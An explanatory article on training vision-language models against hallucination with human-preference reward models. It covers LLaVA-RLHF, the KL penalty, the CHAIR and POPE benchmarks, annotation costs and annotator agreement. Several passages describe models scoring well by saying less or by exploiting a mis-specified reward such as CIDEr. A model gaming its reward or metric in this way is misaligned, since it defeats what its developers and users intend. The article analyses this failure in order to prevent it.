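# Training vision-language models against hallucination with human preference reward models

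## What is hallucination in a vision-language model, and how does learning from human preferences work?

A vision-language model (VLM), also called a large multimodal model or large vision-language model, is a language model that takes both images and text as input. For example, a user can supply a photograph and a question, and the model writes an answer. The answer can be fluent and confident but wrong about the photograph. A hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support, and a statement's grounding is the support that the image gives it.

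One way to reduce hallucination is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method borrowed from the training of text chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the VLM to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA-RLHF as the first VLM trained this way. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2024) published a revised version under the same title.

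### How a VLM turns an image into text

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an open VLM with a vision encoder, a projection layer and a language model. LLaVA-RLHF builds on LLaVA.

The vision encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a network already trained to match pictures with text. It cuts the image into square patches, 14 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarizes its content. The larger LLaVA-RLHF model uses images of 336 by 336 pixels, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The projection layer, a single matrix W, converts the image features Z into H = WZ, vectors of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model, Vicuna, receives these vectors and the question, then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each token depending on the image, the question and the answer so far.

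According to *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), LLaVA's developers trained it in two stages. They first adjusted only the projection matrix, using captioned images, and then adjusted the matrix and the language model together on example conversations about images. The second stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, still presents LLaVA as the minimal template for a VLM built around a language model.

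The language model retains what it learned about which words tend to follow which, but it receives the image through a small connector that developers trained on comparatively little data. Sun and colleagues put LLaVA's fine-tuning set at about 150,000 synthetic conversations, compared with more than 100 million examples for the text-only model Flan.

### Kinds of hallucination

Much of the research concerns objects, because a list of what is in a photograph is easy to check against. Sun and colleagues use a wider definition that also takes in attributes, counts, relations and surroundings. They give these examples of LLaVA's mistakes:

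| Kind of error | Question | What the photograph shows | LLaVA's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Is the jam on the bread strawberry? | Toasted bread, no jam | Yes, strawberry |
| Attribute | What color is the cap of the fire hydrant? | A yellow cap | Red |
| Count | How many oysters are visible? | Five | Three |
| Relation | Where is the yellow boat relative to the white yacht? | In front of it | Behind it |

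The jam question has a false premise, and a grounded answer would point that out instead of confirming a flavor. Sun and colleagues chose questions like it because LLaVA failed on them, so the examples show the kinds of error but not how often each occurs.

### Why fine-tuning teaches a model to hallucinate

Sun and colleagues name two sources of hallucination in supervised fine-tuning, one of which is bad data. LLaVA's developers had a text-only version of GPT-4 write the training conversations. GPT-4 received captions and the positions of labeled objects but not the picture, and some of the conversations it wrote contradict the picture. Automatic filters do not easily catch these errors, and a VLM that learns to imitate them learns to hallucinate.

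Correct training answers can also teach a model to hallucinate. Suppose a person looks at a photograph of a menu and writes, accurately, that the shop is called Roly's Café. The person can read the lettering, but the encoder's output may not capture it clearly enough for the language model to use. In that case, fine-tuning still pushes the model to produce "Roly's Café", and all it can learn from the example is to supply a plausible name whenever a question asks for one. The person writing the answer does not know what the model can make out. Sun and colleagues credit this argument to a 2023 lecture by John Schulman, then at OpenAI. It implies that proofreading would not remove the problem, since the answer contains no mistake.

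If models are guessing, their errors should lean toward whatever is typical, and several studies find that they do. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied earlier captioning systems in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* and found that the ones that hallucinated more made errors a language model would predict from the words alone. For example, one system's caption for an image of a plate of broccoli mentioned a fork that wasn't there. "Fork" was the top guess of a model that predicted the next word from the previous words, but it was not among the top guesses of a model that predicted objects from the image.

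Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found the same tendency in VLMs. They used COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have labeled 80 kinds of objects. COCO also supplied most of the images for the VLMs' fine-tuning data. On average, 46% of the objects that LLaVA hallucinated in an image belonged to COCO's ten most frequent kinds, compared with the 12.5% expected if errors were spread evenly across all 80. In images with a dining table, 56% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables. Zhou (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, also links hallucination to objects that commonly appear together, as well as to the model's uncertainty about an object and the object's position in the text, with errors often occurring late.

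In a preliminary test, Sun and colleagues tried to reduce hallucination by removing bad training examples. They used their reward model to discard 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's data before fine-tuning, but scores on their hallucination benchmark hardly changed. They suggest that imitation gives the model no negative feedback about its own false statements, but also that the reward model may have been too weak to filter well, and the test does not distinguish between these explanations.

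### Learning from comparisons

Preference training supplies the missing feedback, because people judge answers that the model itself produced. It has three stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning** gives a model that can hold a conversation about an image.
2. **Reward modeling** turns human judgments into a score. Developers sample two answers to the same image and prompt, and annotators pick the better one; Sun and colleagues told theirs to prefer the answer with less hallucination. The two answers and the label form a preference pair.
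3. **Reinforcement learning** adjusts the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, so that its answers score well. LLaVA-RLHF uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

The reward model takes an image, a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. For each preference pair, training minimizes this loss:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

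The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. This way of modeling comparisons is called the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the reward model scores one answer 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring answer. If the annotator did prefer it, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If the annotator chose the other answer, which the model gave a 31% chance, the loss is about 1.17. Training adjusts the scores to reduce these losses, and the adjustments are larger when the prediction was wrong.

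The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, so a score has no meaning by itself. The label also doesn't show where an answer went wrong. If both answers in a pair hallucinate, the label still marks one as better, and the reward model learns to score that whole answer higher, including its false statements.

### Reward minus a penalty

In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy writes answers to a set of images and prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximize is an average over these answers:

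average of r(image, prompt, answer) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The reward term pulls the policy toward answers that the reward model predicts people would prefer. The other term, the KL penalty, is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To calculate the divergence, we take the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of giving an answer and the starting model's, then average this over the answers the policy generates. The constant β multiplies the divergence and so controls how strongly the penalty discourages moving away from the starting model. Sun and colleagues used β = 0.1. With that value, if the policy is 20 times as likely as the starting model to give a certain answer, the penalty for that answer is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of 20, or about 0.3, which reduces a score of 1.2 to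 about 0.9.

The penalty is needed because the reward model makes mistakes. If β were zero, the policy could drift toward strange answers that score well only because the reward model never learned to judge anything like them. A very large β would keep the policy from learning anything. The penalty does not measure whether an answer matches the image, and the starting model also hallucinates, so staying close to it does not guarantee truth. The policy has to learn grounding from the reward.

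A reward that measures the wrong thing can increase hallucination, as was shown before LLaVA-type VLMs existed. Rohrbach and colleagues compared captioning systems trained by ordinary imitation with versions trained by reinforcement learning to score well on CIDEr, a measure of how closely a caption resembles captions written by people. For the TopDown system, CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of captions with a hallucinated object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%. Hallucination did not increase in every system, but it did so often enough that the researchers suspected CIDEr penalizes it too lightly.

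Sun and colleagues hope that using human preferences as the reward will discourage hallucination. If annotators prefer an honest "the image does not show this" to an invented detail, reinforcement learning can make such honest answers more likely, which imitating confident answers cannot do. Their example is a question about the gender of a motorcycle's rider, in a photograph where nobody is riding. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and a version with better fine-tuning data answered that he was a man. LLaVA-RLHF answered that the image did not provide enough information and showed only a parked motorcycle.

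In another, less reassuring example, a photograph shows a sign welcoming visitors to Houston, and the reference answer identifies the place as an airport in that city. LLaVA-RLHF named George Bush Intercontinental Airport and placed the scene in its baggage claim area. Sun and colleagues present this as the more helpful answer, but it goes well beyond what the reference answer supports.

### Counting hallucinations: CHAIR and POPE

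Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which checks the objects in a caption against COCO's object labels and human-written captions. It comes in two versions:

- CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned
- CHAIR_s = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

The caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" mentions three objects, but the photograph has no bench. One of the three objects is wrong, so CHAIR_i is 0.33, and CHAIR_s is 1 because the caption contains an error. A program finds the objects by matching words against a list of synonyms, so "player", for example, counts as a person.

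Researchers still use CHAIR, but on much longer texts. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, asks models for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens. CHAIR scores depend heavily on the length of the output and the wording of the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its average output grew from 64 to 91 words and its CHAIR_s rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. A model can also score well by saying less. Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *THRONE* that a model could name one object correctly, answer "a natural scene" for every other image, and get a perfect score. Word matching also causes errors, such as counting a toilet seat as a chair.

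Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a steadier test. It uses questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. The test has three versions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen: at random, by how frequent they are in the dataset, or, in the adversarial version, by how often they appear alongside the objects in the image. Each version has 3,000 questions. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes").

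F1 can be misleading because a model that always answers "yes" has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of 66.7. In Li and colleagues' adversarial test, LLaVA answered "yes" 99% of the time and scored 67.0, so it showed almost no ability to tell present objects from absent ones. Strong models now have high and similar scores. In *To See or To Please* (2026), seven of nine models exceeded 85% on POPE, and less than three points of F1 separated the top six. Small differences between papers are even less meaningful, because evaluators extract the "yes" or "no" from a model's output in different ways, and *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) could not verify which method any of the published baselines it surveyed had used.

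A good POPE score also doesn't guarantee that a model will describe images accurately. Kaul and colleagues show a model that correctly answered "no" when asked whether a picture of a fruit store contained an apple or an orange. Asked to describe the same picture in detail, it placed apples on the left and oranges in the middle and on the right. A yes/no question asks for one decision about a named object, but in a long description the model chooses what to mention, and every sentence about bananas on display makes apples and oranges a more natural continuation.

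It is less clear how common such contradictions are. Li and colleagues checked two other models and found almost none. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects to which it had answered "no", and MiniGPT-4's mentioned 5 of 1,445. But InstructBLIP's captions in their CHAIR tests averaged about eight words, and if the consistency check used similar captions, they left little room for a contradiction. Kaul and colleagues instead asked eleven models for detailed descriptions and had language models judge which objects each text implied. The resulting ranking of the models had a correlation of only 0.2 with their POPE ranking. Eleven models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the result gives little support for using POPE as a substitute for testing long answers.

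POPE's even split between present and absent objects also inflates models' scores, since most of COCO's 80 kinds of object are absent from any given picture. When Kaul and colleagues asked about every kind in every image, the precision of LLaVA-1.5, a later version of LLaVA, fell from 81.9% to 58.7%. Neither POPE nor CHAIR would detect the red hydrant cap, the missing oysters or the misplaced boat, because both check only whether an object is there. Sun and colleagues had also noticed yes/no results that disagreed with detailed descriptions, and wrote a benchmark of open-ended questions, MMHal-Bench, to test LLaVA-RLHF.

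## What are annotators asked to compare, and what does a label cost?

Before fine-tuning their own model, Sun and colleagues set aside 60,000 of LLaVA's training conversations, each containing one or more questions and answers about an image. They used 10,000 of these to collect human preferences. For each of the 10,000, a model wrote two new versions of the last answer, and an annotator was shown the image, the conversation up to that point and the two versions.

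The two answers differ because the model picks each token at random, according to probabilities that are first adjusted by a setting called temperature. Sun and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which means raising every probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A token that was twice as probable as another becomes about 2.7 times as probable, so the answers vary less than they would without the adjustment, but they still vary, mostly where the model was unsure. If both answers contain the same mistake, the annotator has no reason to prefer either one on that basis, and the reward model cannot learn from the label to penalize the mistake.

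It isn't clear which model wrote the answers. According to the body of the paper, it was the model that Sun and colleagues had fine-tuned on better data. According to an appendix, it was the original LLaVA with 7 billion parameters, and their project page also names LLaVA. Reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model, so if the original LLaVA wrote the answers, annotators judged some mistakes that the policy no longer made and may have missed others that it did.

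GPT-4 had written the earlier turns of the conversations, with some errors, so an annotator might have to judge a new answer in a conversation that already contained false statements. For reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues avoided this by using only the first question of each conversation.

### Two questions in a fixed order

Sun and colleagues told annotators to consider honesty first and helpfulness second. An honest answer gives accurate information and expresses uncertainty without misleading the user. They defined hallucinations as inaccuracies that neither the image nor real-world knowledge supports, so a false statement about cats in general would count as well as a false statement about the cat in the picture. The annotator then answered up to two questions:

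1. Which response has fewer hallucinations, given the image?
2. If the first question was a tie, which response is more helpful or less incorrect?

Under these rules, a short, accurate answer beats a detailed, more helpful one that contains even one hallucination. Sun and colleagues wrote in the first version of the paper that they separated the questions to distinguish answers that are merely less helpful from answers that contradict the image. They took the idea from developers of text chatbots, who had collected separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness.

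Annotators received three worked examples. In one, both answers give a beginner skier accurate advice about a photograph, so the choice depends on helpfulness, and the answer that explains the risks of a cross-country slope wins. In another, both answers describe a crowded street and contain errors. The losing answer has two, parked vehicles and an Apple store (according to the explanation, "there is an Apple shop but no Apple store"). The winning answer has one, a man holding an umbrella. Annotators were told to reject the answer that hallucinates "to a greater extent", which could mean more errors or more serious ones. The street example suggests counting errors, but it doesn't show how to weigh one serious error against two trivial ones.

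### The cat on the couch

The remaining example pairs a photograph of a cat on a couch with the question of how the sleeping environment benefits the cat. One answer describes a white cat resting on a black couch "with its front paws tucked under its chest" and presents the pose as a sign of safety and relaxation. The other, more general answer describes the couch as soft, enclosed and cushioned, and explains that cats naturally prefer snug, warm places.

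According to the explanation that accompanies the example, the 80-word descriptive answer hallucinates because it places the cat's paws under its chest, when they are in front of it. The general answer is accurate, so this one detail settles the first question and decides the label, and the annotator never reaches the second question. Sun and colleagues add that the general answer is also more helpful, because it keeps to the benefits the user asked about, but they note that this doesn't matter here.

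The label in the printed example is probably a misprint. It reads "Response 1 has fewer hallucinations", but Response 1 is the descriptive answer, which contains the hallucination according to the explanation just below. A diagram elsewhere in the paper also shows the annotator preferring the general answer. The same label appears in both versions of the paper. If annotators received the same text, one of their three worked examples had a label that contradicted its explanation.

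Even with the right label, the example is ambiguous as training data. The descriptive answer states the color of the cat, the color of the couch and the position of the paws. The general answer makes fewer claims that can be checked against the picture, so it has fewer chances to be wrong, and an annotator who follows the rules has to prefer it. From many such pairs, a reward model could learn to check where the paws are, but it could also learn to score vague answers higher.

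### One score for two questions

A preference pair does not record whether the annotator chose a response because it hallucinated less or because it was more helpful, so the loss treats both kinds of choice alike. Sun and colleagues train one reward model on all of them.

This weakens the strict order of the two questions. Suppose the reward model learns to subtract 1 point for a false detail and add 0.5 for each useful remark. An answer with one false detail and three useful remarks scores 0.5, while an accurate answer with no useful remarks scores 0. An annotator who follows the instructions would choose the accurate answer, but the policy would learn to write the other one. Training on such choices would increase the deduction for a false detail, but the loss does not guarantee that the deduction becomes large enough to outweigh any amount of helpfulness.

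Sun and colleagues considered training a separate reward model for honesty and combining its score with a helpfulness score so that honesty takes priority, but they left this for future work. Such a system could, for example, count helpfulness only once an answer's honesty score passes some threshold.

### What 10,000 preferences cost

Sun and colleagues hired 28 annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and selected them with a five-question test. They report a cost of $3,000 for 10,000 preferences, or 30 cents each, in the introduction to their paper, but $5,000 including trials, or 50 cents each, in an appendix to the 2024 version. The trials may explain the difference. The higher figure is the better guide for planning a similar project, since a new labeling task will need trials too.

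A single judgment probably cost less than 50 cents. Each annotator labeled about 540 items on average, for a total of roughly 15,100 judgments, and dividing $5,000 by that total gives 33 cents. The final dataset contains 10,000 judgments. The rest presumably include the trials and the pairs that several people labeled so that the researchers could measure agreement.

The annotators did very unequal amounts of work. The median annotator labeled about 278 items and the least active labeled 30, but the most active labeled 4,006, which works out to more than a quarter of all the judgments. If that person had an unusual idea of what counts as a hallucination, or tended to overlook small details such as the position of a cat's paws, the reward model would learn that habit as if it were a general human preference.

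Sun and colleagues released the 10,000 preferences for noncommercial use, so other researchers can train on them without paying for new labels.

### Ranking several answers at once

Later researchers asked more of each annotator. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 120,000 human-labeled pairs, about twelve times as many as Sun and colleagues. They started with over 10 million questions from existing datasets, including LLaVA-RLHF's, grouped them by image similarity, and sampled from every group to preserve variety. This left 29,997 questions: about 23,800 on ordinary images, 4,235 on videos, and 1,999 that test safety.

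Strong models of the time wrote the answers. Four, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered the questions about images and safety, and three answered those about videos. Annotators therefore compared answers from different models rather than two samples from the same one. This exposes the reward model to a wider range of answers, but those answers may not contain the mistakes that a smaller policy would make.

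The annotator graded each answer on three five-step scales, for faithfulness to the image, helpfulness and ethics, and wrote down the reasons. The annotator then ranked all the answers, taking every criterion into account, and justified the ranking. A very helpful answer with a slight error can therefore rank above an accurate but unhelpful one, which Sun and colleagues' rules would not allow. The data also include the separate grades, so a developer who cares most about hallucination can use the faithfulness grades alone. To earn the top faithfulness grade, an answer must also include useful additional details, which would reduce the advantage of a vague answer like the one about the cat.

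Zhang and colleagues also handled ties differently. If several answers were equally poor, the annotator wrote a correct one to serve as the preferred answer. If several were equally good, the annotator inserted errors to create a worse one. This makes use of ties that would otherwise provide no training signal for the reward model. However, errors a person invents may be easier to spot than those a model makes by filling in what is typical of a scene.

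This work took more than 50 annotators two months, while eight researchers checked the labels and sent back poor ones. Questions that called for a long answer about an image took over 8 minutes each on average. The dataset has 9,575 of them, so these alone took at least 1,280 hours. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, each question would cost about $2, or 50 cents a pair, since the dataset contains about four pairs per question. That equals Sun and colleagues' higher figure, but doesn't include pay for the researchers who checked the labels.

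The price per pair is low because an annotator who has studied an image and read four answers can rank them all, and a ranking of four answers contains six pairs. But if A is better than B and B is better than C, the pair A over C adds no new judgment. So 120,000 pairs from rankings contain less information than 120,000 separate comparisons would.

### Marking the words that are wrong

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, did not ask for comparisons at all. They took 4,000 photographs from COCO and had InstructBLIP write four detailed descriptions of each. Ten annotators, who had all scored at least 85% on a training course, then went through the resulting 16,000 descriptions and sorted parts of sentences into four categories:

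- **Accurate:** the objects are in the image, and the text describes them and their relationships correctly.
- **Inaccurate:** an object is missing from the image, the description of it is wrong, or an interpretation of the scene is implausible.
- **Analysis:** the text offers a subjective interpretation that the image can't directly confirm.
- **Unsure:** the annotator cannot decide.

Gunjal and colleagues do not report what their dataset, M-HalDetect, cost. To make the task less tedious, they let annotators skip a few words in sentences with many parts, and they treated unmarked words as accurate. Annotators mostly skipped punctuation and phrases such as "The image features", but a hallucination they overlooked would also be labeled accurate.

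Some researchers have collected other kinds of detailed labels. According to *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023), the dataset for a system called RLHF-V has 5,700 pairs. Each pair contains a model's answer and a version in which a person corrected the hallucinated parts, so the two differ mainly in the error. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) introduced MFHaluBench, a test set in which people labeled each hallucination as an error about an object, an attribute or a relationship, and scored its severity.

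The descriptive answer about the cat shows how much these designs differ. The table gives the record that each would plausibly produce for it:

| Dataset | Size | Record of the descriptive answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | 10,000 pairs | Worse than the general answer |
| MM-RLHF | Over 120,000 pairs | A lowered faithfulness grade, a short reason that mentions the paws, and a rank |
| M-HalDetect | 16,000 descriptions | "Tucked under its chest" is inaccurate, "black couch" is accurate, and "a sense of safety and relaxation" is analysis |
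| RLHF-V | 5,700 pairs | Worse than a copy of the same answer with the position of the paws corrected |

The two answers in the LLaVA-RLHF pair differ in content, wording and level of detail as well as in the claim about the paws, and any of these differences could explain the choice. The losing answer also contains correct statements about the white cat and the black couch, so training may lower the score for mentioning them. Correcting this takes many more pairs in which accurate details appear in the winning answers.

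In the street example, where both answers hallucinate, marked words would show one error in the winning answer and two in the losing one. Developers can also derive comparisons from marked words, but they can't recover the wrong words from a set of choices. M-HalDetect has four descriptions of each photograph, written in response to the same prompt, so ranking them by their share of inaccurate words would give up to six pairs per photograph, or up to 24,000 in total.

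M-HalDetect's categories do not record whether a description is useful, so a description that mentions only the obvious can receive perfect marks. Gunjal and colleagues used the dataset to steer InstructBLIP away from hallucination, and noticed signs that its descriptions had become slightly more generic and perhaps less precise. They suggest that future datasets should also label how informative a description is, which would be similar to Sun and colleagues' second question.

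## How often do annotators agree, and do they check the image?

Sun and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on a held-out set of answers, compared with the 50% expected if they chose at random between two answers. The finished reward model picked the same answer as the annotator in 65% of 500 validation pairs, which Sun and colleagues describe as near the human figure.

This makes the reward model look almost as good as a human annotator, with little room to improve. Whether that is true depends on why the annotators disagreed. Some may have overlooked a mistake, or the two answers may have been about equally good.

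### What 69% agreement implies

Suppose one answer in every pair really is better, and each annotator identifies it with the same probability p. If annotators make mistakes independently, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.69

This gives p ≈ 0.81. About 19% of the labels would then be wrong, and even a perfect reward model would match only 81% of them. An imperfect reward model that is right with probability q also matches a label when both are right or both are wrong:

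0.81q + 0.19(1 − q) = 0.65

This gives q ≈ 0.74. Under these assumptions, an annotator is right 81% of the time and the reward model 74%, a gap of seven points, compared with four in the published figures.

The estimate for the reward model is rough. With 500 validation pairs, the 65% has a margin of error of about four points, so q could be anywhere from 68% to 81%. Sun and colleagues also used those pairs to decide when to stop training, which may have made the result slightly too favorable.

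### Pairs without a clear winner

The calculation treats every pair as equally difficult. Suppose instead that annotators always choose correctly on an easy 38% of the pairs and guess at random on the other 62%. They would agree on all of the easy pairs and half of the others, which again comes to 69%. But a perfect reward model could now match only 69% of the labels, because it would match the random guesses only half the time. A reward model that scored 65% would be choosing correctly on about 89% of the easy pairs.

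If annotators make independent mistakes and never do worse than chance on any pair, a reward model's highest possible expected score is somewhere between 69% and 81%. The published figures are therefore consistent with a reward model that still has a lot to learn and with one that has learned nearly everything it can from its labels.

Some pairs probably lack a clear winner. According to the explanation for the street example, "Apple store" is a hallucination because the photograph shows an Apple shop, but many English speakers use the two words interchangeably. The intended distinction may be between a business that sells Apple products and one that Apple runs, but the explanation doesn't mention this. An annotator who accepts "Apple store" would find one error in each answer, call the first question a tie and choose the more helpful answer, which could reverse the label. Two careful annotators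 could therefore disagree even if they see the same things in the photograph.

More detailed guidelines can settle some of these disputes. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) introduced SHEEP, a dataset for which annotators marked the hallucinations in 20,000 answers about images. Its guidelines count a claim as a hallucination if it is more specific than the image supports. For example, "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the photograph shows a generic tropical beach, but "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background.

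The 69% agreement figure is also hard to interpret because Sun and colleagues don't explain how they counted ties on the first question. Two annotators could count as agreeing even if they picked the same answer for different reasons.

### Mistakes that annotators share

Annotators who overlook the same thing do not make independent mistakes. If two people both fail to notice where the cat's paws are, they may agree on the wrong answer. Suppose this happens in 10% of pairs. For overall agreement to be 69%, annotators must then agree on about 66% of the remaining pairs, which implies that they judge about 78% of those pairs and 70% of all pairs correctly. The overall figure is well below the 81% estimated earlier.

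Mistakes that annotators share are particularly harmful because the usual checks do not detect them. These mistakes raise agreement, and a reward model that learns them scores better on validation pairs with the same mistakes.

### Seven people made most of the judgments

The busiest annotator made 4,006 judgments, just over a quarter of the total, but may have supplied up to 40% of the labels in the final dataset of 10,000 pairs. The share would be 40% if each pair has one label and the dataset includes all of this annotator's judgments. Sun and colleagues don't explain which judgments they kept when several people labeled the same pair.

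The work was also unequal among the other annotators. A quarter of the 28 annotators labeled 81 items or fewer, half labeled 278 or fewer, and three quarters labeled 419 or fewer. If each of the 21 least active annotators had labeled the maximum for their quarter, they would have made only about 5,400 of the roughly 15,100 judgments, so the other seven must have made at least 64%.

The reward model thus learned human preferences largely from seven people. Its validation score would not show whether it had learned their personal habits, because the same people probably labeled most of the validation pairs. Developers could test for this by using validation labels from people who labeled none of the training data. They could also divide the work evenly, as Mickus and colleagues did by assigning about 1,250 answers to each annotator.

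### Do annotators look carefully?

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of how long annotators look at an image while comparing a VLM's answers, or of which parts they check. Sun and colleagues do not report how long each judgment took, but we can guess from its cost of about 33 cents. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, that pays for about 79 seconds. The two answers about the cat total about 150 words, which would take around 50 seconds to read at the pace measured in the study described below. That would leave about half a minute to examine the photograph and decide.

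Other projects have allowed more time. In *HREF* (2024), a text-only dataset, annotators spent about three minutes on each comparison. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), which covers answers about very long videos, the median was 7 to 11 minutes, similar to the 8 minutes that MM-RLHF's annotators needed for questions with long answers. These figures do not separate time spent looking at images or video from time spent reading.

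The closest evidence on annotators' attention comes from a study of text comparisons. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) blurred a prompt and two chatbot answers so that participants had to move the mouse over the words to read them. The 300 participants each compared 10 pairs of answers, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

Participants paused on only about 55% of the words in the answers. Some skipping is normal, since readers barely pause on words such as "a" and "the". But the skipped words were concentrated near the ends of answers, especially rejected ones, which suggests that people often decided before they finished reading.

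This would be a problem for hallucination labels, because VLMs often make mistakes late in a description. An annotator who stops halfway through an answer cannot penalize an invented object in its last sentence. If most annotators do this, the reward model gets little evidence that late mistakes matter, and agreement between annotators will not reveal the problem. De Langis and colleagues found that pairs of participants who agreed had read about as much of the text as pairs who disagreed (58% and 57% of the words). They conclude that skimming does not necessarily make labels worse, but two people who skip the same sentence can also agree because neither saw the mistake.

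Participants went back to reread something in 54% of the trials. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials, to the rejected answer in about 25%, and to the prompt in about 26%. People who agreed with each other reread more, while people who disagreed went back and forth more between the two answers. Annotators judging a VLM's answers need to keep returning to the image to check each claim. If they return to it as rarely as these participants returned to the prompt, they will often check from memory, but the study had no images, so it can't show whether they do.

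We also don't know how often annotators miss particular kinds of errors, such as wrong counts or mistakes about small objects. SHEEP could help answer this because it includes 1,600 answers in which people deliberately included mistakes. The writers produced roughly equal numbers of inventions, wrong descriptions, misread text and wrong counts, and they had to make every mistake discoverable from the image. Annotators still marked some of these answers as free of hallucinations. Mickus and colleagues expect such disagreement because people differ about what counts as a hallucination, so it would be wrong to blame inattention for every case.

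In the eye-tracking study *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026), people who compared two AI-generated images shifted their gaze toward the one they would choose about a second before they responded. The study suggests using gaze to estimate an annotator's confidence and give uncertain labels less weight. But choosing the better of two images does not require checking a text against either of them. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) builds on a reward model that receives gaze data along with the text, but a program predicts that data from the text, so it does not show what an annotator looked at.

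### Order, length and fluency

Answer order does not seem to sway people much. De Langis and colleagues randomly placed the two answers on the left or right and found no preference for either position. *PlaylistEval* also found no position preference among its human annotators, although the models that judged the same kind of material did favor a position.

The effect of length is harder to assess. In de Langis and colleagues' data, the chosen answers averaged 142 words and the rejected ones 130, but longer answers may also contain more useful information. To isolate the effect of length on hallucination labels, researchers would have to show annotators the same false statement in a short answer and in a long one. They could test fluency by rewriting an answer in a clumsier style without changing its claims. None of these studies includes such an experiment, so they don't test the common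 suspicion that polished, detailed answers make errors harder for annotators to notice.

### Students, crowdworkers and experts

Agreement has been somewhat higher in newer datasets, though their annotators answered different questions. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) paid experts $250 an hour to judge VLM answers for a test set. SHEEP's annotators, mostly university students, earned about €15 an hour.

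The next table shows the results as the percentage of the time that two annotators agree. For SHEEP, agreement is scored on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a score of 0.41 on a yes/no question converts to (1 + 0.41)/2, or about 70%. Yasunaga and colleagues report that three experts were unanimous 61% of the time. When the experts split two to one, one of the three possible pairs still agrees, so two experts agree 61% + 39%/3 = 74% of the time.

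| Source | Annotators | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 28 crowdworkers | Which answer is better? | 69% |
| Mickus and colleagues | 47 trained annotators | Does this answer hallucinate? | 70% for random VLM answers, 79% for answers written by people |
| Yasunaga and colleagues | Paid experts | Is this answer correct? | 74%, rising to 83% with new instructions |

The experts' higher agreement could come from their expertise, the instructions or the question, since judging whether one answer is correct is a different task from weighing the errors in two. Agreement also depends on the material. In SHEEP, the same group of annotators agreed more often about mistakes that people had planted than about those that VLMs made. Their agreement also ranged from about 65% for answers by Qwen3-VL to 75% for answers by Gemma 3, so a dataset can appear more or less reliable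 because of the model that wrote its answers.

Even annotators who agree that an answer contains a hallucination may disagree about where it is. Mickus and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the text that both annotators marked by the text that either marked. The average was between 0.32 and 0.45, depending on the VLM. In one example, a user asks what the black sheep is doing, and the VLM answers that it is grazing with its head down. All three annotators marked the black sheep as invented, but one marked four short phrases, another two longer passages, and the third the whole answer. Labels on individual words, like those in M-HalDetect, therefore give annotators more ways to disagree than a single choice between answers does.

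The best evidence comparing crowdworkers and experts on the same items again comes from text. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analyzed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of the items, though they could also declare a tie, which made chance agreement lower than in a choice between two answers. On 2,885 items, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups preferred opposite answers on 9.2% of these items.

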